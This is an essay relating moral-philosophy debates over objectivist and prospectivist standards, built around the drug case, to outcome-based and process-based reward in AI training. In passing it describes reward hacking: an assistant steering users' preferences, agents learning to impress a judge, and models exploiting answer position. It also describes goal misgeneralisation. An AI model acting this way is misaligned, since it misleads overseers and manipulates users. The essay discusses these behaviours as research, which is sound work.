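# Outcome-based and process-based reward as objectivist and prospectivist standards of right action

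## Two standards of right action and two ways of rewarding an agent

Objectivism and prospectivism are rival views in moral philosophy about how to act when the results are uncertain. An objectivist holds that the right act is the one that is in fact best, whether or not anyone could have known it. A prospectivist holds that the right act is the one with the best prospects given the agent's evidence. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a choice that seems similar when they train a system by scoring its behaviour. They can score how things turned out, which is outcome-based reward, or how sound the system's steps and decisions were, which is process-based reward. One might therefore expect outcome-based reward to produce agents that act by the objectivist's standard, and process-based reward to produce agents that act by the prospectivist's. We can test this idea by working through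 the numbers in a well-known example about a doctor.

### The drug case

Frank Jackson published the example in 1991, and Donald Regan had used one with the same structure in 1980. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, quotes a later version by Michael Zimmerman, who gave prospectivism its name. Jill, a doctor, must choose between three drugs for her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B will relieve the complaint partly. One of drugs A and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and on Jill's evidence each has a probability of one half of being the cure. Giving no drug would leave him permanently incurable. A is in fact the cure. Jackson's text, which Mason (2013) reproduces in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, uses different letters, and A is the drug that gives partial relief.

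Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 80 and death −1000. The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. B has an expected value of 80, while A and C each have an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × (−1000) = −450.

| Drug | Value if A is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value | Chance of being the best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
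| A | 100 | −1000 | −450 | ½ |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| C | −1000 | 100 | −450 | ½ |

Jill knows before she chooses that giving drug B is not the best act, because whatever the facts are, one of the other drugs would be worth 20 points more. But B has the highest expected value, by 530 points.

Smith reports Zimmerman's view that the advice to give B fits a wide range of values and probabilities, and the calculations support it. Zimmerman's own values are milder (50 for the cure, 40 for partial relief, −100 for death), and they give an expected value of −25 for A or C and 40 for B. If p is the probability that A is the cure, then on the earlier values A has a higher expected value than B only when 100p − 1000(1 − p) is more than 80. Jill would therefore have to be close to certain that A is the cure before it made sense to give it, with p above about 0.98 on those values and about 0.93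 on Zimmerman's.

In a review of Zimmerman's later work for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mason describes a "powerful inclination" to say that Jill ought to give drug B. Mason notes that some objectivists are unmoved by this and insist that Jill ought to give the drug that would in fact be best.

### Facts, evidence and belief

In *On What Matters*, Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" that people conflate in ordinary talk, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* quotes his definitions. Three of them give the standards of right action relevant here. An act is right in the fact-relative sense if it is best given all the facts, known or not. It is right in the evidence-relative sense if it has the best prospects given the evidence available to the agent, and in the belief-relative sense if it would be best were the agent's beliefs true.

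The objective, subjective and prospective senses of "ought" can each require a different act in the same decision. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman describes another of Jill's consultations, in which one drug would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that a second would be, and the evidence she has, but has not used properly, supports a third. Jill is told that she ought objectively to give the first drug, subjectively the second and prospectively the third, and she complains that nobody has answered her question. Zimmerman sides with her and holds that only one "ought" can settle what she must do, whereas Parfit thinks people need all of the senses.

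Parfit defines the evidence-relative standard by asking what would be wrong if the agent believed what the evidence supports and those beliefs were true. In the drug case, that test gives the wrong answer. Jill already believes, correctly, that one of A and C cures, the other kills, and B helps a little. Given these facts, the best act is A or C, not B. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, makes the same point with one of Parfit's own examples. Floodwater threatens 100 miners, who are all in one of two shafts, but the rescuers do not know which. If they flood one shaft, they have an even chance of saving everyone or losing everyone. If they flood both, they save 90 for certain. Flooding both is plainly the responsible choice, yet the rescuers' true beliefs imply that flooding only one of the shafts would be better.

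Zimmerman's first, rough formula has a similar defect. Under it, the agent should do what is *probably* the best option, and B has no chance of being the best. Under his improved formula, in Smith's summary, the agent should choose the act with the greatest "expectable value", which in the drug case amounts to the expected value in the table. So "best prospects" has to mean something like weighing every possible result by its probability. Expected value is the usual way to do this, though not all prospectivists insist on it. Mason allows that guarding against the worst case may sometimes be more moral, for instance when the risk falls mostly on one person.

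Objectivism is the view that the fact-relative standard settles what is right. Mason lists G. E. Moore and the early W. D. Ross among its defenders. Prospectivism is the view that the evidence-relative standard does, and its defenders include J. J. C. Smart, Jackson, Zimmerman and Mason herself. H. A. Prichard later persuaded Ross to adopt subjectivism, on which what is right depends on what the agent actually believes. Kiesewetter's *What kind of perspectivism?* (2018) instead distinguishes "perspectivism", on which obligations depend on what the agent knows, believes or has reason to believe, from "anti-perspectivism", which is the denial of that view.

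In practice, objectivists and prospectivists disagree about cases of good and bad luck. Kiesewetter retells a case of bad luck from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Billy comes home at nine, as he always does, and flips the switch in his hallway. Through coincidences that nobody could have predicted, this sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and burns his neighbour Alice. Thomson holds that Billy was obligated not to flip the switch; T. M. Scanlon and others hold that he did nothing impermissible. Zimmerman gives an example of good luck while discussing Ross. Jill throws a cloth over the drugs, reaches underneath, and happens to pull out the best one. She has given the right drug by the fact-relative standard, but she has been reckless by the evidence-relative standard.

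Mason observes that people move between the standards according to what they want from a judgment. Suppose Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug is the cure. She may say that the right thing would have been to give the cure, because she wants to do better next time. Her patient, who wants doctors to be rational, may say that she was right to play it safe. Someone who trains an AI agent has both interests, because the agent should learn from what happened and also finish training with sensible decision-making habits.

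### How training by reward works

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by having it try things and scoring how well it does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes it as a framework for making sequences of decisions under uncertainty, with delayed consequences and limited information. The agent receives an observation, which is information about its situation, and takes an action. The reward is a number that records how well the agent did by some measure the designers chose. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes.

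For a program that prescribes drugs, the observation might be John's record and the medical literature, the action a choice among drugs A, B, C and no drug, and the policy a neural network that turns the record into a probability for each choice. These probabilities may be poor at first. The program works through a large number of cases and receives a reward for each choice, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that choices with higher rewards become more probable for similar records. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. After training, the policy stays in place but the program no longer receives rewards.

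Language models fit the same scheme. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treated each line of a written solution as an action, and the problem and the lines so far as the observation. In one of their simplest methods, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the correct answer. They repeated this for five rounds and picked the best resulting model.

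A policy's choice can depend only on the observation. If John's record does not show whether A or C is the cure, the prescribing program cannot follow the rule "give whichever drug cures", however the designers compute the reward. It can learn to give A, B or C, or to choose among them at random.

### Scoring the result or scoring the decision

An outcome-based reward is a training score that depends on the result of the agent's actions. In the most common example, from mathematics, the score is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. A process-based reward is a training score that depends on the quality of the agent's steps or decisions, judged apart from their result. Uesato and colleagues had people read solutions line by line and mark the first major mistake. Lines before the mistake counted as correct, and that line and all later ones as incorrect. The team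 used these labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new solutions in the same way.

Uesato and colleagues say in a note that the distinction applies beyond mathematics to any sequence of actions, since a supervisor can always judge either the actions or their results. For the prescribing program, an outcome-based reward could be the value of what happens to John (100, 80 or −1000). A process-based reward could be a mark that experienced doctors give after seeing the record and the prescription, but before anyone knows the result.

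One of the solutions that Uesato and colleagues print resembles Jill's lucky dip under the cloth. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got 12, which is the right answer. A reward for the final answer gives this solution full marks, though a reader checking each line would take marks off for the false step.

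The terms are recent. In 2022 Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, published a case for supervising process and credited most of the ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. It placed AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, designers optimise the whole system for its final results. At the other, they break a task into parts that people can understand and supervise the reasoning in each. Ought preferred the second approach for two main reasons. First, the results of long-range forecasts or policy decisions arrive too late, or are too expensive to obtain, to be used for training. Second, a sufficiently capable system will find ways to raise whatever measure of results its designers use.

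One of Ought's examples is an AI that advises on business decisions. An outcome-based version would train on business returns and so favour actions that look good "in hindsight". A process-based version would imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor "in foresight", after a thorough evaluation. This distinction closely resembles the dispute between objectivists and prospectivists, though Ought does not mention that dispute.

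Experiments followed quickly, all on mathematics. Uesato and colleagues ran the first full comparison, on school-level word problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. But among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. Those two figures are noisy because human raters often disagreed about what counted as a fault, but the direction of the difference fits the face-mask example.

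OpenAI then tried a harder set of problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models had to pick the best of 500 candidate solutions. The one trained on step-by-step labels chose correct answers significantly more often than those trained on results, so judging the process worked better even when success was measured by results. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) adds that it was unknown how far this finding would apply beyond mathematics.

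That result should be applied to Jill's case with caution. In a mathematics problem, sound steps lead to the right answer and faulty ones seldom do, so the two rewards mostly agree. Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed with the human labels for individual steps more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%), though they warn that this may be specific to mathematics. In the drug case, the sound decision never gets the best result and the reckless one gets it half the time, so a comparison on word problems is little evidence of which habits either reward would produce there.

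### Current practice

By 2026 outcome-based reward was a standard part of training language models to reason, usually under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". "Verifiable" means that a program can check the result, by comparing an answer with the key or running tests on code. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard form, in which a matching answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and the policy is trained to maximize the expected reward. According to *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), OpenAI's o1 was the first model to apply the method at scale, and DeepSeek-R1 and a Kimi model made it public. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one advantage of the method is that it needs no human feedback.

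Process-based reward has come back into use with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by searching, running code and using other tools. An agent may take dozens of steps and receive a single reward at the end. As *Lean4AgenticRL* explains, every step then gets the same credit, including the useless and mistaken ones. Developers therefore also score individual steps, often using another language model as the judge. If a program can already solve the task, it can judge the steps instead, as in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026). Models that score steps also help choose among several candidate answers after training, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as central to that work.

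*VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off in engineering terms. A check on the final result is reliable and hard to cheat as long as the checker is trustworthy, but it doesn't show which steps helped. A learned judge of steps gives much more information per attempt but may be biased, badly calibrated or open to manipulation. The engineers want process rewards mainly because one number at the end of a long task is too little to learn from, whereas a prospectivist would want them because that number may reflect luck.

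The two kinds of reward also overlap. It is often unclear whether an agent's individual action was correct, and according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers then have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. The resulting score is assigned to a step but based on results.

### The reading and how to test it

The interpretation tested here is that outcome-based reward trains an agent toward the fact-relative standard, and process-based reward trains it toward the evidence-relative one. This interpretation joins two separate literatures, and it looks right for a single decision. If A is the cure, a score based on what happens to John ranks A first with 100, B second with 80 and C last, which is the objectivist's ranking. Doctors who see only what Jill saw will rank B first, whether A or C is the cure.

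A moral standard can be applied to a single act by one doctor, but in training, a reward shifts a policy over many cases, including some with identical records but different facts. A score can rank the acts in every case as an objectivist would and still produce a policy that no objectivist would recommend.

For any particular reward, then, the main question is whether it favours the safe drug or a gamble on one of the others once training is complete. The agent's attitude to risk matters almost as much. A sure 80 has the same expected value as an even chance of 160 or nothing. An agent that always takes the sure 80 is risk-averse, and one that always gambles is risk-seeking. Either habit could be an unintended result of how the designers compute the score.

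An agent could also get a high score in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that trains on its users' overall satisfaction and learns to nudge them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. They argue that scoring the assistant's individual actions would remove that incentive, because a later change in the users would no longer affect the score for the action that caused it. But the score would then depend on whoever judges the actions, and an agent can learn to impress a judge without making better decisions.

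## What an agent learns when actual results are averaged over many trials

Suppose the developers of the prescribing program score it by the value of each patient's result (100, 80 or −1000). Each score on its own favours the objectivist's choice, but with enough of them the program will learn to give B, the prospectivist's choice, because training responds to the average score for each choice. That average depends on how often each drug turns out to be the cure.

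### From single scores to a policy

Let x be the patient's record and s the fact missing from it, which is either "A cures" or "C cures". The program is given x but not s. It performs an act a and receives v(a, s), the value of the act's result given s.

Now take all the training cases with the same record x. The program can't tell them apart, so it has to follow the same rule in all of them. If it always takes act a, its average reward over those cases is

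E[v(a, s) | x] = the sum, over every possible s, of P(s | x) × v(a, s)

where P(s | x) is the share of those cases in which the hidden fact is s. A program that chooses at random gets a weighted average of these amounts, which can't exceed the largest of them. The policy with the highest total reward therefore takes, for each record, the act with the highest E[v(a, s) | x]. This is the act's expected value given the observation. If the shares match the probabilities that the evidence supports, it is also the act a prospectivist would recommend.

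Suppose that among 100 patients with John's record, A would cure 50 and kill the other 50, and C would do the reverse. Giving everyone A, or everyone C, yields a total reward of 5,000 − 50,000 = −45,000. Giving everyone B yields 8,000. Giving each patient the right cure would yield 10,000, but no program with access only to the record can do that.

So B is the best policy under this reward, but the program still has to learn to choose it. In one simple method, the gradient bandit algorithm, the program keeps a number for each drug, and a higher number makes it more likely to choose that drug. After the program gives a drug and receives a reward R, the algorithm raises that drug's number by η × (1 − π) × R, where π is the current probability of giving the drug and η is the step size, which sets how fast the program learns. It lowers every other drug's number by η × π × R, using that drug's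 own π. If R is negative, the chosen drug's number falls and the others rise.

Suppose the program starts with a probability of one third for each drug, and η is 1. If it gives A and A cures, A's number goes up by ⅔ × 100, or about 67. If it gives B, which cures only partially, B's number goes up by about 53. But if it gives A and A kills, A's number drops by about 667. Averaged over all choices and results, the first trial raises B's number by about 118 and lowers A's and C's by about 59 each.

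Mei and colleagues (2025) proved in *Small steps no more* that with any fixed step size this algorithm converges, with probability 1, on the act with the highest average reward. The proof covers one-step decisions with bounded rewards and assumes that no two acts have the same average. Drugs A and C both average −450, so the proof does not strictly cover the drug case, though Mei and colleagues expect the result to hold without that assumption. The theorem also does not specify how long convergence takes. In a simulation with four possible acts, all ten runs with a step size of 1 found the best act quickly. With a step size of 1,000, three of the ten runs were still far from it after a million trials.

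### Forecasters that learn from what happened

Forecasting is a good test of this argument because researchers can compare the probabilities a model learns to state with how often the events occur. A common score for forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

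Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 70%. If the event happens, a forecast of 100% gets a perfect score of 0, while a forecast of 70% gets 0.09. In hindsight, the best forecast is always either 100% or 0%. But over many such events, always forecasting 100% gives an average score of 0.30, while always forecasting 70% gives 0.21, the lowest possible. Scoring rules are called proper when the true probability is the best forecast on average. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a forecast of 70% can only be calibrated in aggregate, since about 30% of such events should not happen.

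In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast events using only news from before a cutoff date, while a second model read later news and determined what had happened. The forecaster trained on 5,120 questions with a proper scoring rule as its reward, and nobody graded its reasoning. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.22 to 0.10. It also did better than a model seven times its size that had not received this training. The forecaster became better at judging from the evidence it had, even though it was graded using facts it could not have known.

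Nobody knows the true probability of most real events, so Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, also ran an experiment on artificial data. They sorted questions into 20 categories and gave each category a hidden rate of "yes" answers. They then trained a very simple model with rewards based on single yes-or-no answers. With two standard training methods, the model's probabilities closely matched the hidden rates, with a calibration error of 0.005 or less.

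A reward for results can also teach an agent to look for better evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting agent that runs its own searches. They divided its shortfall into an "information gap", the loss from missing relevant material that was available at the time, and a "reporting gap", the loss from misjudging the material it found. Training reduced the agent's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions, and further tests showed that the gain came from both better searching and better judging. Training can also improve an agent while reducing how much it searches. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a similar agent, whose calibration improved by 30–40% while its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

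The same applies to the drug case. Suppose the program could, for a 5-point penalty, order a blood test that reveals which drug is the cure. Testing and then giving the cure is worth 95, compared with 80 for giving B straight away. If the test were available during training, the program would learn to order it.

### Tomasik on praise as a reward

Unlike these forecasting papers, *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* (Tomasik, 2013) connects reward directly to right action. It treats praise and blame as rewards in reinforcement learning. Suppose we praise people in proportion to the suffering their acts prevent and blame them in proportion to the suffering they cause. If they learn to maximise their average reward, they will end up doing what a utilitarian would recommend, even if we never ask about their intentions.

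In Tomasik's example, Mariko's family lives by fishing. She can't stop them from killing fish, so she volunteers to do it herself with a quick method that destroys the brain, rather than let the fish suffocate. In 1% of cases she misses, and the fish may suffer more than it would have from suffocation. Tomasik gives suffocation a value of 0, a successful quick kill +1 and a failed one −1. Mariko's average for the quick method settles around 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, which is more than 0, so she keeps using it. Blaming her for each failure does no harm in the long run, because the praise for her successes far outweighs it.

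Tomasik thinks averaging actual results fails when there are too few trials. He cites Noam Chomsky's view of the Cuban Missile Crisis, that the absence of a nuclear war does not excuse the leaders who risked one. Nobody can rerun the crisis many times to find the average result. Tomasik argues that in such cases we should estimate the expected value from what we already know and base praise and blame on that.

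Learning from results can also be a mistake when we already know the odds. In another of Tomasik's examples, you may toss a fair coin. Heads sends one more chicken to a factory farm, and tails spares two. Each toss spares half a chicken on average, so you should toss, and getting heads is no reason to stop. Suppose a learner starts with no view about the coin and always picks the option with the better average so far. If the first toss comes up heads, tossing averages −1 and not tossing averages 0, so the learner never tosses again. This would happen to half of all such learners.

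Most real cases lie in between. Tomasik suggests starting from prior estimates and letting each new result change them only a little. He would rely on results for small, frequent acts where failure is not serious, and on expected value where we have strong prior knowledge or failure would be a disaster.

His companion essay, *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism*, applies the idea to medicine. Bob can choose a procedure that causes ten minutes of pain for certain, or one with a 10% chance of causing twenty minutes of pain and a 90% chance of causing none. The second causes two minutes of pain on average. If Bob picks it and is unlucky, Tomasik says, we should still call his decision right, because we want him to choose it again next time.

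Here Tomasik uses the word "right" as a kind of reward, and he discusses an objection from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. If Agnes has always done as much good as she could, punishing her as a scapegoat might still do more good than leaving her alone, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had done something wrong. Tomasik accepts the point and replies that he is not very interested in defining wrongness.

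In AI training, Norcross's objection is a reason to distinguish the standard the grader uses from the standard the agent learns. By the prospectivist's standard, Mariko does nothing wrong when she misses, but a negative score for the miss helps teach her the right policy. Similarly, developers can score every prescription by its actual result without believing that a doctor who gives B acts wrongly.

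### Conditions for the result

The argument requires a reward proportional to value. Doubling every score, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the ranking of the averages unchanged. Changing the relative distances between scores can reverse the ranking, as a simple right-or-wrong score does in the drug case. Tomasik notes that people often break this condition because losses affect them more than gains. If condemning one chicken feels three times as bad as sparing one feels good, a coin toss that either spares two chickens or condemns one feels like −0.5 on average, and the person will refuse a bet that would do good.

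Training must also change the policy, on average, in the direction that raises the average reward. One of the methods that Bereket and Leskovec tested does not do this, and it made their model badly overconfident. The program also needs enough trials for the average to reflect the real odds, and getting enough is hardest when the worst results are rare.

The program must have the same kind of information in training as it will have in use. Suppose the developers train it on old records, some of which include a note, added after treatment, saying which drug worked. The program can earn 100 points in those cases by reading the note, but a new patient's record won't have one. This is why Turtel and colleagues hid all news from after the cutoff date. Xu et al. describe a subtler possibility, that rewarding a model for a single known result encourages it to explain that result rather than form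 beliefs that the earlier evidence supported.

### Whose evidence the agent follows

The facts must also occur about as often in use as they did in training. In the formula above, P(s | x) is a frequency in the training cases, not the agent's own degree of belief. The "evidence" the policy follows is therefore the observation together with whatever frequencies the developers' cases happened to contain.

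In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks with memory. In one task, an agent had 20 turns per round to choose between two slot machines, and the researchers drew new payout rates at random for each round. The agents learned only from their total reward. By the end of training, they did about as well as an ideal player who knows how the rates are drawn and updates correctly after every turn. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), an earlier theoretical paper, had predicted this result, explaining that training on many sampled tasks approximates an average over all the hypotheses the agent might face. In effect, the researchers' choice of tasks gave the agents their starting beliefs. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to implement the best policy, or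 training may not converge on it.

Prospectivists disagree about which probabilities should count. Mason favours the probabilities it would be reasonable for an agent to assign over those the agent actually assigns. Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies use objective probabilities. Training frequencies can differ from all of these, and in the drug case a small difference is enough to change the best choice.

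| Share of patients for whom A is the cure | Average value of A | Average value of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −450 | 80 | B |
| 90% | −10 | 80 | B |
| 95% | 45 | 80 | B |
| 99% | 89 | 80 | A |

Suppose A was the cure for 99% of the patients in training, so the program learned to give A. It then goes to work in a region where A is the cure for only 90% of patients with the same record. If it keeps giving A, it will kill ten patients in every hundred instead of one, and the average result will be 90 points worse than with B. The opposite mistake does much less harm. A program trained on even odds would give B in a region where A cures 99%, and the average result would be only 9 points worse than with A.

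Whether the first program acts wrongly by the prospectivist's standard depends on what it could have known. If nothing in the record points to the change, the program's evidence may still favour A. If each record now includes a bulletin with the new death rate, the evidence favours B, but the program may keep giving A because such bulletins never affected its reward in training. A language model might even state the new odds correctly when asked and still prescribe A.

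Language models can pick up misleading patterns of this kind. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which the right answer to every multiple-choice training question was option A. The reward was correct for every question, but the models learned to choose answers by their position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the change, though unevenly.

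### What giving B reveals about the agent's goal

The averaging argument predicts what an agent will do in situations like those it trained on, but we can't infer from it what goal the agent has acquired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

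In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both make exactly the same policies optimal in every training situation. They prove that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal if the two goals lead to very different behaviour outside training and the training method does not favour some agents over others that do equally well in training.

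The drug case is ambiguous because an agent would give B whether it maximises expected value, always avoids the worst possible result, or simply prefers the drug labelled "B". A new drug, D, that cures 999 patients in 1,000 and kills the other one would distinguish the first two agents. Its expected value is 99.9 − 1 = 98.9, so the first agent would switch to D, while the second would stay with B. Developers could add cases like this to the training set, but only the ones they think of.

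When the reward doesn't settle which goal an agent learns, other features of the training process can. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then had them choose between new pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. In about 90% of new pairs, a simple ranking of the objects predicted which one an agent would pick more often. The agents generally cared more about shape than colour, though the reward had not favoured either. When Brown and Young then trained agents to reach a second object, the agents still valued features of the first. These were simple agents in toy mazes, so their particular preferences may not carry over to language models.

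Giving B does not even show whether an agent cares about results or about making reasonable choices. An agent that wants John to recover will give B because it can't tell which of the other drugs would kill him. An agent that only wants to choose well on the evidence it has will also give B. The blood test could distinguish the two agents, because only the one that cares about John's recovery has a reason to order it.

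## Rewarding only the act that was in fact best

When developers score the prescribing program in proportion to the value of each result, it learns to give drug B. A strict objectivist might object that this reward doesn't match her standard, by which giving B is simply wrong, and so is giving the drug that kills. To train the program on that standard alone, developers would use a best-act reward, which is 1 if the drug chosen was in fact the best one available and 0 otherwise. Every score would then be correct by the fact-relative standard, but the program would learn to risk John's life, because giving B would always score 0.

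### What the program learns from a best-act reward

| Drug | Score if A is the cure | Score if C is the cure | Average score | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | ½ | 50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | ½ | 50 |

Among 100 patients with John's record, giving everyone A earns 50 points and kills 50 people, while giving everyone B earns no points and kills nobody. Any mixture of A and C also averages half a point per patient, so the policies that never give B score highest under this reward.

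The average of a score that is always 1 or 0 is just the share of cases in which it is 1. For a record x and an act a, the average best-act reward is therefore

P(a is the best act | x)

and the policy with the highest total reward takes, for each record, the act that is most likely to be the best. This is the rough formula that Zimmerman discarded because B has no chance of being the best.

This happens in the gradient bandit algorithm because a score of 0 changes none of the program's numbers, and B always scores 0. B's number can therefore only fall, and it does so whenever A or C cures. From the same starting point as before, it falls by 1/9 on average on the first trial, while A's and C's numbers each rise by 1/18. A drug that kills also scores 0, so under this algorithm a death has no effect on the program.

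Making the bad result worse would not help, because the wrong drug would still score 0 even if it killed John's whole family as well. Making B better would not help either, as long as it stayed slightly worse than the cure.

A best-act reward can also favour the safer option, so calling this program risk-seeking isn't quite right. Suppose one drug is worth 80 for certain, and another is worth 100 for 40% of patients and 79 for the rest. The uncertain drug averages 87.4 and is never more than one point worse than the safe one. But the safe drug is better for 60% of patients, so the reward favours it. The program plays safe here and gambles in the other case. Both choices are bad because the reward depends only on how often an act turns out best, regardless of the margin.

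This reward also gives the program no incentive to find out more. Ordering the blood test and then giving John the cure is worth 95, but giving him the cure straight away would have been worth 100. If the developers score the whole course of treatment, testing is never the best act and always scores 0, as B does. The program would therefore guess, even though testing would save every patient and be worth only 5 points less than the best act.

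### Zimmerman's conscientious doctor

No objectivist recommends that policy, and it would be unfair to blame objectivism for what a training algorithm learns from objectivist verdicts. But the drug case also creates a difficulty for objectivists, and Zimmerman based his main argument on it.

As Smith presents it, the argument is about the "ought" that concerns a morally conscientious person deciding what to do. Zimmerman holds that such a person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong overall. Jill is conscientious, and nearly everyone agrees that a conscientious doctor would give B. She also knows that B is not the best drug. If she were an objectivist, she would have to believe that giving B is wrong and give it anyway. A conscientious person doesn't do that, so giving B can't be wrong, and objectivism is false.

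The argument depends on the drug case's unusual structure, because objectivists have a good answer in ordinary cases of ignorance. Littlejohn, in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*, describes a doctor whose evidence all indicates that drug C is a complete cure. She gives it, and the patient dies. An objectivist can say that she acted wrongly but has an excuse, since she was trying to do what was best. Jill can't use that excuse, because she knows for certain that B is not the best drug. Nor can the objectivist say that Jill gives B to reduce her risk of acting wrongly, because, as Littlejohn points out, giving B maximizes that risk by the objectivist's standard.

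Littlejohn suggests another reply for the objectivist. An adviser may think that a student ought to go to law school, know that she won't apply, and so tell her to choose the best philosophy programme she can get into. The adviser is still conscientious, despite recommending something less than the best. Perhaps Jill's thought is similarly conditional: *given* that she can't tell A from C, she ought to give B. Littlejohn admits that the objectivist would still have to explain how such conditional obligations work.

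Smith, who thinks that both an objective and a subjective "ought" have a place in morality, argues that Zimmerman's premise can't support his argument. Suppose Jill's evidence about moral philosophy makes it 99.998% likely that objectivism is true. She should still give B, though she would then be almost certain that she was acting wrongly. Zimmerman accepts that a conscientious person may *risk* acting wrongly. His argument therefore depends on a sharp difference between being certain that an act is wrong and being 99.998% sure, and Smith sees no reason for one.

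Smith also turns Zimmerman's argument against prospectivism. Smith imagines another doctor, Harry, whose patient Renee has a tremor. He can do nothing or give her treatment F or G, and any of the three might cure her. At worst, she would lose the use of a foot if he did nothing, her left hand if he gave her F, and her right hand if he gave her G. Harry has no idea of the probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expectable value. By the prospectivist's standard, then, Harry knows that doing nothing is wrong. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing rather than risk one of Renee's hands. If so, Zimmerman's reasoning would refute prospectivism and support a rule of avoiding the worst possible result, but another case could then be used against that rule. Smith concludes that the reasoning is faulty.

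Zimmerman later agreed that Harry should do nothing, and he revised his view so that only the evidence an agent has used counts. In *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* (2006), he had already conceded that there may be no very helpful answer to someone who asks what to do when she doesn't know what she ought to do.

Littlejohn's own counterexample to prospectivism depends on arithmetic. You can give a patient a drug worth 40 for certain. Your old statistics professor has two others, one worth 80 and one that kills the patient, worth −200. He will tell you truthfully which is which if you correctly solve a probability problem about defective widgets. If you get it wrong, he will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell the truth. You answer 75%, and he says drug A is the one worth 80. Your answer is correct, so a full use of your evidence favors A, but Littlejohn would not trust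 his own mathematics enough to give the patient A.

A prospectivist can reply that doubts about one's arithmetic are evidence too. With the values Littlejohn assigns, A has a higher expected value than the safe drug only if the doctor is more than about 71% sure of the answer, so a doctor with serious doubts should give the safe drug. Littlejohn worries that this reply lets confidence determine obligation, and people can be overconfident.

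A trained program is often in a better position than Harry to choose well. In a note, Smith gives probabilities that the colleague might have had in mind, which give doing nothing an expected value of −24 and treatment F an expected value of 7. If developers scored a program by the value of each outcome on many patients like Renee, it would learn to prefer F to doing nothing, even without being given the probabilities. It would be in Harry's position mainly with patients unlike any in its training.

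### Graham's defence of objectivism

Peter Graham rejects Zimmerman's premise about conscientious people. Killing John would be a far more serious wrong than curing him only partly. In a later paper, *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*, Graham describes a conscientious person as more concerned to avoid an act the more wrong it is. On this account, giving drug B is wrong, but Jill is still conscientious, as Zimmerman says, when she knowingly commits this minor wrong to avoid an even chance of committing a terrible one.

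Objectivists separate wrongness from blame. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, gives a case much like Thomson's story of Billy. Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet, but she doesn't know that flipping it will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. An objectivist will say that flipping the switch is wrong but that Chen is blameless if she does it. Graham adds that she would be to blame if she *didn't* flip it, since as far as she can tell she would be refusing to help for no reason.

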